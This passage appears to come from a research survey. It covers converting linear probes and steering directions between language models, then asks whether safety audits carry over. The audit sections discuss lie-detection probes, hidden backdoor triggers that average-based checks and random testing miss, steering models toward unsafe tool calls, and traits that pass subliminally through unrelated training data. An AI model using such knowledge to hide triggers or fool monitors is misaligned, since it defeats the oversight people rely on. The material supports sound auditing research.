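Suppose that an input with activation vector h in Model 1 has the activation vector h′ = A h in Model 2, where A is an invertible matrix. As noted earlier, a steering direction v then becomes v′ = A v, while a probe w becomes w′ = A⁻ᵀ w. The steering rule follows from A(h + v) = h′ + A v, and the probe rule from

w′·h′ = (A⁻ᵀ w)·(A h) = w·h.

For the same reason, w′·v′ = w·v. Steering by v therefore changes the probe's output by the same amount in both models.

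If the map also adds a constant vector t, the steering rule stays the same, because a displacement is the difference between two activations and t cancels in the subtraction. A probe with a bias b needs a new bias, which Yao and colleagues give as b − w′·t.

In the earlier example of two models with identical predictions, A has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). We can use the vector (1, 0) in Model 1 as both a steering direction and a probe.

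| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering direction | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probe | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Angle between them | 0° | 45° |
| Inner product | 1 | 1 |

In Model 1, the vector (1, 0) is both the probe and the steering direction, but in Model 2 the probe is (0.5, −0.5) and the steering direction is (2, 0). Steering input 2 in Model 1 moves its embedding from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which raises the logit of label b from 0 to 1 and leaves that of label c at 1. In Model 2, adding (2, 0) to the input's embedding, (1, 1), has the same effect on the logits. Adding the probe instead raises b's logit only to 0.5 and lowers c's to 0.5. Using the steering direction as a probe also fails. The correct probe gives 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, but (2, 0) gives 4 and 2, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both inputs.

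The two rules agree if A is a rotation or reflection, since such a matrix equals its own inverse transpose. If A also scales everything by one factor, the two rules give vectors that point the same way and differ only in length. The choice of rule therefore matters to the extent that A stretches some directions more than others. It may matter less between language models whose maps are close to rotations, like the maps Murphy and Brostow used to transfer steering directions.

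When two models have different widths, the matrix that maps one to the other is not square and has no inverse, so researchers fit one map A from Model 1 to Model 2 and a second map B in the other direction. To probe Model 2, they map its activation h′ back to Model 1 with B and apply the original probe w. Since w·(B h′) = (Bᵀ w)·h′, this is the same as using the probe Bᵀ w in Model 2. If B is the exact inverse of A, this probe equals (A⁻¹)ᵀ w, as before.

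### What the theorem guarantees

If two models have equal output distributions and the diversity condition holds, the theorem guarantees that A exists for their last layers. Every last-layer probe and steering direction in one model then has an exact counterpart in the other. Marconato and colleagues also consider a more selective kind of steering, which changes the most likely answer to one query without changing the answers to other queries. They give conditions under which this kind of steering follows from the linear representation of queries, a property that equivalent models share.

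The map A has to be found from the models themselves, because the theorem does not give its value. Someone who has both models' weights can calculate it for the last layer from the unembeddings, as in the worked example. Otherwise, people usually run both models on the same inputs and fit a map to the paired activations. This takes at least as many inputs as there are dimensions, and in practice many more. If the two models are only nearly equal, the converted probe also loses some accuracy. The bound of Nielsen and colleagues limits this loss when the logit distance is small.

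Steering strength does not carry over automatically either. Researchers often scale a steering direction to length 1 and then choose how strongly to apply it. In the example, A doubles the length of (1, 0) but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. No single factor converts strengths from one model to the other, so researchers have to set the strength again for each direction.

Cosine thresholds have the same problem. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 in Model 1, while their counterparts in Model 2, (2, 0) and (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Someone who treated two directions as the same concept when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 would count two concepts in Model 1 and one in Model 2, even though the models make identical predictions.

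Some interventions use a vector in both roles at once. Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues added a direction to the activations in one experiment and removed it from them in another. To remove a direction, one measures how much of it an activation contains, which is what a probe does, and then subtracts that amount, which is a displacement. The exact counterpart in Model 2 therefore needs both converted vectors:

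h′ − (w′·h′) v′.

For the direction (1, 0), this formula turns Model 2's embedding of input 1 into (0, 0) and leaves its embedding of input 2 at (1, 1), which matches the effect of removing the direction in Model 1. Deleting the component along (2, 0) instead would turn (1, 1) into (0, 1) and change a prediction that should have stayed the same.

### Why hidden layers are different

Most probing and steering happens in hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a broad study of traits such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which both techniques worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model.

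In a hidden layer, a linear map between two models' ordinary activations is enough to convert a probe, because the probe only reads activations that ordinary inputs produce. Converting a steering direction takes more than this map, because steering can create an activation that no input would produce, and its effect depends on how the later layers respond. Two models could match perfectly on all ordinary text and still respond differently to such an activation. This cannot happen in the last layer, where the logits are a linear function of the embedding, even for embeddings that no input would produce.

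Angles in an attention head's query and key spaces have even less meaning than angles in the residual stream. The head computes inner products between queries and keys. Yao and colleagues note that, in plain dot-product attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the network's function unchanged. Embeddings and unembeddings have the same freedom. Normalizing the residual stream does not restrict this freedom for queries and keys.

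The experiments below all use hidden layers and compare models of different sizes or from different developers. A converted direction that works is evidence for universality, but not for the theorem, which doesn't cover hidden layers or these pairs of models. To test the theorem, researchers could extend the comparison of seeds suggested earlier. They would calculate A from the unembeddings of each pair of seeds, then check whether probes and steering directions convert better between the last layers of pairs with a smaller logit distance.

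### Stitching one model to another

Brown and colleagues stitched BERT models together directly, but researchers usually put a simple fitted map between the early layers of one network and the later layers of the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. For each pair, they ran both models on the same web text and trained a map in each direction between their residual streams to predict the other model's activations. They added a penalty to encourage the two maps to undo each other. They chose the larger model's layer by its SVCCA score with the smaller model's layer.

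| Where the text enters and leaves | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Enters the smaller, leaves the larger | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Enters the larger, leaves the smaller | 3.35 | 2.73 |

The figures are next-token losses, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues consider the stitched models' performance close to that of the originals. This is fair for GPT-2, where stitching the small model to the medium one gives a loss no higher than the small model's own. But it overstates the result for Gemma, where the same small-to-large combination has a much higher loss than either model. A linear map from Gemma 2B evidently does not provide everything that the later layers of Gemma 9B use.

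Part of what is missing may be due to the smaller model having fewer dimensions. Gemma 2B has 2,304 and Gemma 9B has 3,584, so a linear map from the smaller model can reach only a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions in the larger one. Moving a whole sparse autoencoder (SAE) this way doubled the share of the activations' variance that it failed to explain, from 21% to 42%. The converted SAE was still a useful starting point for further training, and in the Pythia pair it cut the computation needed for a good SAE on the larger model by 30% to 50%.

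Chen and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and used the backward map to convert them for the 160-million-parameter model. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the converted probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features did less well without retraining, especially at recognizing programming languages and human languages.

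The steering experiment used directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language. Each direction came from comparing average activations on parallel texts in English and that language, and was tested on 163 prompts that did not ask for the language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for six of the 20 languages. Without steering, that share was at most about 1%.

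| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Steering vectors for German and Spanish converted almost perfectly in both directions between the models, while those for Czech failed in both. Conversion tended to work better for languages that are common in web text, probably because the maps were trained on mostly English text, which contains little information about how the models represent Czech. The steering method may also have contributed. It set the activation's component along the vector to a typical value for the language, rather than adding a fixed vector. This uses the vector as a probe as well as a displacement,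 but the vector was converted using only the rule for steering.

In the French result, the converted direction looks far better than Gemma 9B's own direction, which hardly worked. A model's own direction is not necessarily the best one available, so it can be a poor baseline.

Steering directions for general instructions, such as a required format, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took those directions from the end of a chat prompt. Such prompts contain special formatting tokens that do not occur in the text used to train the maps.

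They also compared structural SAE features with features tied to meaning. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, were those that stayed active when another model rewrote a sentence to change its meaning but keep its structure. These features converted fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to convert either well or badly. A map's average success is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work for a particular concept.

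### Steering large models from small ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that the representations of models with the same tokenizer and training data differ by a linear map plus a constant. They fitted such a map from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B on about ten million tokens. In one test, they used the map to convert the 2B model's direction for refusing harmful requests. They applied the converted direction to the 9B model at a range of strengths and averaged GPT-4.1's ratings of 15 answers at each strength. It had much the same effect as the 9B model's own direction. On most of a larger set of multiple-choice tasks, converted directions also shifted the 9B model's preferences in a similar way to its own directions.

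Their conversion adds the map's constant to the steering direction, giving A v + t instead of the A v derived above. Even a direction of zero, which should do nothing, then becomes the nonzero push t. If t is long compared with A v, directions for unrelated concepts would all come out similar. The steering results suggest that the constant did not overwhelm the directions in these tests, but leaving it out would have been a cleaner test of the hypothesis.

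Bello and colleagues also mention a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map and reported mixed or negative results for linear maps.

Models that act through software tools are a more demanding case. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied requests for harmful actions, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A model can refuse such a request in words and still propose the tool call that carries it out. In each of three smaller models, they looked for the direction in which activations differed between inputs that led to more unsafe calls and inputs that led to fewer. They then used a linear map to convert that direction for a larger model of the same family. They fitted the maps only on harmless inputs, using the 256 directions in which each model's activations varied most.

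The table shows how much steering towards unsafe calls increased their frequency, in percentage points. Each figure is based on 800 responses to 40 scenarios in five languages.

| Smaller and larger model | Converted direction | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Steering the other way reduced unsafe calls by 7.7 points in the larger Ministral and 35.2 points in the larger Llama. Qwen had no such test because neither Qwen model made eligible calls in the data used to set the steering strength. Accuracy on ordinary tool use changed by less than three points throughout, so the interventions did not simply make the models worse at using tools.

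The comparison between the two columns is uneven because each direction was applied at its own strength, chosen by experiments on the larger model. In the larger Llama, for instance, the native direction was applied at twice the strength of the converted one. The Qwen result may show that conversion is most useful when the larger model provides few examples for estimating its own direction, since the larger Qwen rarely made unsafe calls.

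In the control tests, random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.6 points in the larger models, so adding an arbitrary direction was not enough to produce the effect. But in the larger Llama, a direction estimated from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 points for the converted direction. The converted direction's effect therefore cannot show that the map carried over what the smaller Llama had learned about unsafe calls in particular.

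The measured effects also depend on which AI judge labels the calls. For the larger Llama, the estimated reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points across three judges, and no human checked their labels.

### Do probes convert better than steering directions?

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering directly in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, which come from three different developers. They converted directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to each of the other two, which gives 12 cases. They took all the activations from a layer a little before the middle of the network. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia passages, without labels for either concept.

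They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. Each steering direction was the difference between the average activations on positive and negative examples. Stronger steering has a larger effect on everything, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

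| | Share of the receiving model's own performance |
|---|---|
| Converted probes, above chance | 81–91% |
| Converted steering directions | 44–93% |

For example, if a model's own probe ranks 97% of pairs correctly, a converted probe that keeps 85% of that probe's advantage over guessing ranks about 90% correctly. The probe kept a larger share than the steering direction in 11 of the 12 cases.

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by these criteria, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. In two cases both the probe and the steering direction converted well, and in one only the probe did. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the advantage of probes as a tendency. The 12 cases also involve only three models, so they are far from independent.

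Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The models' own probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scale the ranking score drops only a little even when the two groups become much less separated. When separation is measured directly, converted probes kept 65% to 79% of it, which was still more than steering kept in nine cases.

Errors in the maps may explain some of the loss in steering. The maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the concepts. Steering with a converted direction may also move activations outside their usual range, where later layers can respond differently, as described above. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

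A third concept, which marked questions a model could not find the answer to, showed the same tendency. Steering towards it made the model more likely to say that it did not know. Converted probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. On questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, converted steering directions produced 30% to 79% of the intended increase in "I don't know" answers. Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the two conversion rules and found that each kind of direction converted well only under its own rule.

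### The best probe and the best steering direction

Even within one model, the direction that detects a concept best may not be the one that changes it best. Suppose that true and false statements differ on average by 1 in each of two coordinates, and that unrelated variation has a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. A good probe relies mostly on the first coordinate, and in the simplest case the best linear probe points along (1, 1/9). But turning a typical false statement's activation into a typical true one's requires changing both coordinates equally, along (1, 1).

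Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes. In all three models, the best probes lay near the first extreme and ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference between averages. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference between averages. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as that difference. For sentiment, it steered about as well, though other directions in the range steered better than either.

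The difference between averages converts by the steering rule, while the ideal probe converts by the probe rule. A direction that works well as both a probe and a steering direction in one model can therefore work well as only one of them in an equivalent model.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make a related objection to steering with a probe, calling the addition of a probe vector to an embedding "a basic type mismatch". They propose adding the probe vector to the model's average unembedding instead, then finding the embedding that produces the new average. The average unembedding is the mean of the vectors g(y), weighted by the probability the model gives each token y. They prove that, among all embeddings for which the probe gives the desired output, this one changes the model's predictions least, as measured by KL divergence.

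In one example, Gemma-3 4B completes a sentence that calls for a verb such as "operate", and the aim is to change the verb to "operates". Adding the probe to the embedding also gave probability to unrelated words such as "to" during the change, while the new method moved probability from one verb form to the other.

The method also gives identical predictions in two equivalent models when it is applied with the original probe in one and the converted probe in the other. This is because unembeddings convert by the same rule as probes, apart from a constant that cancels. Ordinary addition does not guarantee this, as the two-model example showed. Park and colleagues developed the method for representations that feed a softmax, so it applies directly to the last layer but not to the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

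### Is a steering direction unique?

A model may have many steering directions that work about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the logits by approximately J v, where J is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each activation. If J u = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have approximately the same effect on the logits.

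In the last layer, the diversity condition ensures that adding any nonzero vector changes the probabilities, so no two steering vectors have the same effect on the predictions. In a hidden layer, J varies with the input, so u must have no effect for any input, and that requirement is harder to satisfy than the argument suggests.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering direction, which hardly changed the scores that automatic classifiers gave the resulting texts. They also compared steering directions from two different methods. These were often far apart, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the texts again received similar scores.

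Their other measurements fit the explanation less well. If the added vectors had no effect on the model, the logits would have stayed the same. But in Qwen, adding another vector of the same length as the formality direction moved the logits almost as far as steering with the formality direction did. The classifiers evidently missed large changes in the model's predictions.

The estimate of how many directions have no effect is also weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 139 dimensions, but they used 200 prompts, which can reveal at most 199 dimensions in any model. A direction in which activations rarely vary may also still have a strong effect on the output. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that quite different directions can change a trait by similar amounts on a coarse measure.

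In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama-2 7B Chat and similarly found that seven ways of wording the training prompts gave steering vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Effectiveness varied much more between behaviours. For some, steering had the intended effect on most questions, while for others it often had no effect or the opposite effect.

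A steering vector is the average of many differences, each between the activations for a pair of contrasting prompts. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where these differences pointed in similar directions and where the vector clearly separated positive examples from negative ones. Joschka Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

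Conversion can't fix an unreliable direction, because even an exact counterpart in the second model would be just as unreliable. Both measurements need only the first model, so researchers can make them before converting anything. A converted direction may differ from the second model's own without being any worse, since two working directions found within that model can differ as much. Comparing how the converted direction and the model's own direction affect its behaviour is therefore a better test than comparing the directions themselves.

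## Does a safety audit of one model tell us about another?

A safety audit checks a model's behaviour or internals for an unwanted property, such as a tendency to deceive or a hidden objective. Audits take a lot of work, and developers keep changing their models by retraining, fine-tuning, distilling or compressing them. It would save effort if the result for one model also held for its modified versions, or even for models from other developers.

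If two models gave the same probabilities after every possible input, any finding about one model's behaviour would hold for the other. Under the diversity condition, any linear finding about the last layer would hold too, but findings about hidden layers might not. Real models are never this close, so we need to know which findings still hold when models differ slightly.

### Positive and negative findings

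Some audits end with a positive finding, such as a direction in activation space that tracks whether the model is lying. In others, the auditors search for a hidden objective or a mechanism for deception and do not find one.

If an audit finds a direction that tracks lying in one model, auditors can convert it for the next model and test whether it separates that model's known lies from its honest answers. A negative finding is a claim about every mechanism the model might have and every input that might trigger one, so auditors can test it in another model only by searching again. It may be wrong about the second model because the first search missed a mechanism that both models have, or because the second model has one that the first lacks. A linear map that fits both models' activations on ordinary text doesn't rule out either possibility.

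### One input in a million

Suppose two models make identical predictions except on one input in a million, which contains a trigger for harmful behaviour in the second model. On a triggered input, the first model gives almost all its probability to one token, such as the start of a refusal, while the second gives that token only 0.0045%. The KL divergence on that input is the negative logarithm of 0.000045, or about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The average over all inputs is

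10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats.

The KL divergence that remained after Yang and Park trained poor models to copy a good one's outputs was over 2,000 times as large.

Logit distance does not solve this problem, because it is also an average over inputs. A 10-point difference in one logit on the triggered inputs adds only about 0.0001 to the squared distance. Random testing is also unlikely to reveal the difference. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including a trigger. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million inputs. If the trigger is a secret password, it may never occur in ordinary text.

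A guarantee that two models agree on average can be enough for a probe that detects something common, because rare disagreements barely reduce the probe's accuracy. But that guarantee provides almost no support for the claim that a model never does something.

### Probes on unrelated models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models without fitting a map. They described each input by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred fixed anchor examples. Both models process the same anchors, so a probe trained on these angles can run on either model, whatever its width. To avoid choosing a layer, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles. The method compares angles, so it relies on more similarity between models than identifiability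 theory guarantees.

The table shows the same kind of ranking score that Sadeghi and Becker used, on which guessing would get 50%. The first two columns are averages over the models used to develop the method, and the last three are for models from other families.

| What the probe predicts | Own probe | Imported probe | Imported, OLMo-3 7B | Imported, Gemma-3 12B | Imported, GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
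| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails prompts) | 94.9% | 86.4% | 79.2% | 63.0% | 57.5% |
| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat prompts) | 87.5% | 83.6% | 87.6% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| Correct maths solutions | 81.8% | 78.0% | – | – | 52.4% |

The BeaverTails scores for the last three models are imprecise because fewer than 5% of their answers were unsafe. The maths result is clearer. The imported probe did little better than guessing on GPT-OSS, but a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored nearly 79%, so the information was present and the imported probe failed to detect it. An auditor who took that failure as evidence that the information was absent would have reported a false negative.

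In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used the same idea to detect lying. A probe trained on one model family had an average ranking score of 93% on two others, and 82% when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The second figure is more informative because many of the lie prompts shared a role-play template while the honest prompts were plain questions, so a probe could score well by recognizing the template. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

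In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, Liars' Bench, which contains lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. They repeated the same procedure on each model instead of reusing one direction. Each model played deceptive and honest characters, and the difference between its average activations for the two groups served as its lie detector. In three of the models, this method ranked lies above honest answers more reliably than probes trained on a single dataset did, but it failed on Qwen. When they set the detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

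A detector can also fail on a new kind of lie within one model. In some of the lies, Llama-3.3 70B falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The benchmark's own probe ranked only 12% of these pairs correctly, usually rating the honest answer as more deceptive. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well. A claim that a direction tracks lying should therefore specify the kind of lie and the layer, even within one model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, trains a separate probe for each of the four models.

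### Successors of an audited model

A safety audit should be easier to reuse when one model descends from another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and the base model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but ranking scores on the main test set changed by no more than three points. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in score. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so activations can shift a lot in other directions without affecting it.

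The thresholds carried over less well. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%.

The results in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) are less encouraging. Duan trained four kinds of safety probe on two models, then retested them after updating the models, in 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the ranking score by five points or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning with small add-on matrices (LoRA) did so in 43% to 54%.

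The two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's most stable probe used the same prompts as Tsatsos's main test, and it had large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. *NeuroFilter* (2026) likewise reports that privacy probes trained on a base model became less accurate at most layers of its chat version. How well a probe survives fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on what it detects.

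The lost accuracy was usually recoverable. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 failing probes, meaning that each regained at least half of what it had lost or reached a ranking score above 70%. The relevant information was apparently still present in the fine-tuned models, but in different coordinates.

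Even so, a finding may apply less broadly after further training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generalize between sycophancy and other kinds of untruth much better in base models than in chat models. An auditor who found one direction for both in a base model could not assume that it would still cover both after chat training. Even less may carry over to a different base model. Tsatsos recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used a direction to detect models with planted triggers, and that it worked across different hidden goals but not across base models.

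### Comparing two models directly

Model diffing compares the internals of two models, usually a model and its fine-tuned version. Auditors who have already examined the first model can then concentrate on what changed.

One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once. For a given input, each feature has a single strength zⱼ but two directions, dⱼ in the first model and d′ⱼ in the second:

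ĥ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ and ĥ′ = Σ zⱼ d′ⱼ.

A feature that both models share can appear to belong to only one of them if its direction has almost no length in the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the usual L1 penalty can shrink a direction to zero merely because the feature contributes less in that model.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies a modified crosscoder to models with different architectures. It reports a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3 8B and a copyright refusal mechanism in GPT-OSS 20B, each with a matching, measurable difference in behaviour. Someone who audited only Llama would not have learned about GPT-OSS's copyright mechanism.

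A simpler method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or hiding a word. It averages the differences over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average to the models' activations made them write text resembling their fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

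However, the trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. So although model diffing narrows the search, its negative findings, like any others, are weak evidence that a successor learned nothing new.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model with a preference for cats writes lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them comes to favour cats as well. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, observed it when teacher and student shared a base model. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes their theory, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

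Most tests between unrelated models have found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried and failed to pass a liking for three animals between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that was good at counting letters. Training on its answers to unrelated instructions improved the counting of a student built on the same model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

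But different starting weights do not guarantee protection. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between base language models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect vanished when all the weights were trained, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that it does not depend on LoRA.

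If a teacher model has a bad trait, auditors have good reason to examine its students, especially those with the same base model. Finding nothing suspicious in the training data does not rule out a bad trait in a student, and neither does testing only for the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) experimented with colours, animals and cities and found that another trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more direct check that identifies the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

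### When could auditors reuse a result?

Three checks would make a strong case for reusing a positive finding:

1. The models agree on the inputs that matter to the audit, such as harmful requests, suspected triggers and situations that reward lying. Auditors should look at the largest disagreements as well as the average.
2. A map fitted on some of these inputs also works on the rest. Ordinary text is a poor substitute, as Sadeghi and Becker's maps showed.
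3. The converted probe works on fresh, labelled examples from the target model, with a new threshold. The number of examples limits the conclusion. If a probe catches all of 300 known lies, it could still miss about 1% of such lies (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

For a negative finding, the third check amounts to a new search. Auditors can test how sensitive that search is by planting a behaviour in a copy of the target model and trying to find it. But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces.

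### Does reuse save much work?

The argument for reusing an audit is that the hardest steps need to be done only once. These are deciding what to look for, collecting examples, and finding a layer and direction that work. Converting the result for another model then takes little more than running both models on the same text. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On the 70-billion-parameter version, it had a ranking score of 94.8%, compared with 96.0% for that model's own probe. Duan could also predict which probes were most likely to fail on an updated model before testing it, so auditors could check those first.

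However, a linear probe is easy to train, so *NeuroFilter* recommends retraining it after fine-tuning. Auditors need labelled examples to validate a probe from another model, and they could often use those examples to train a new one instead. The most laborious part of an audit is the search for problems that nobody has described yet, and a clean result on another model does little to shorten it. Reuse therefore saves the most work when labelled examples are scarce or when the new model is nearly the same as the old one, as after quantization. A fine-tuned or unrelated model needs its own search for hidden behaviour, though problems found in earlier audits can help auditors decide where to start.

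Regulators already have to decide how much to allow one model's safety evidence to be reused for another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relaxes some duties, including publishing safety summaries, for models considered "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that a developer can avoid independent external evaluation by showing that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Yet McCoy's BERT models behaved very differently on unusual sentences despite having nearly equal benchmark scores.
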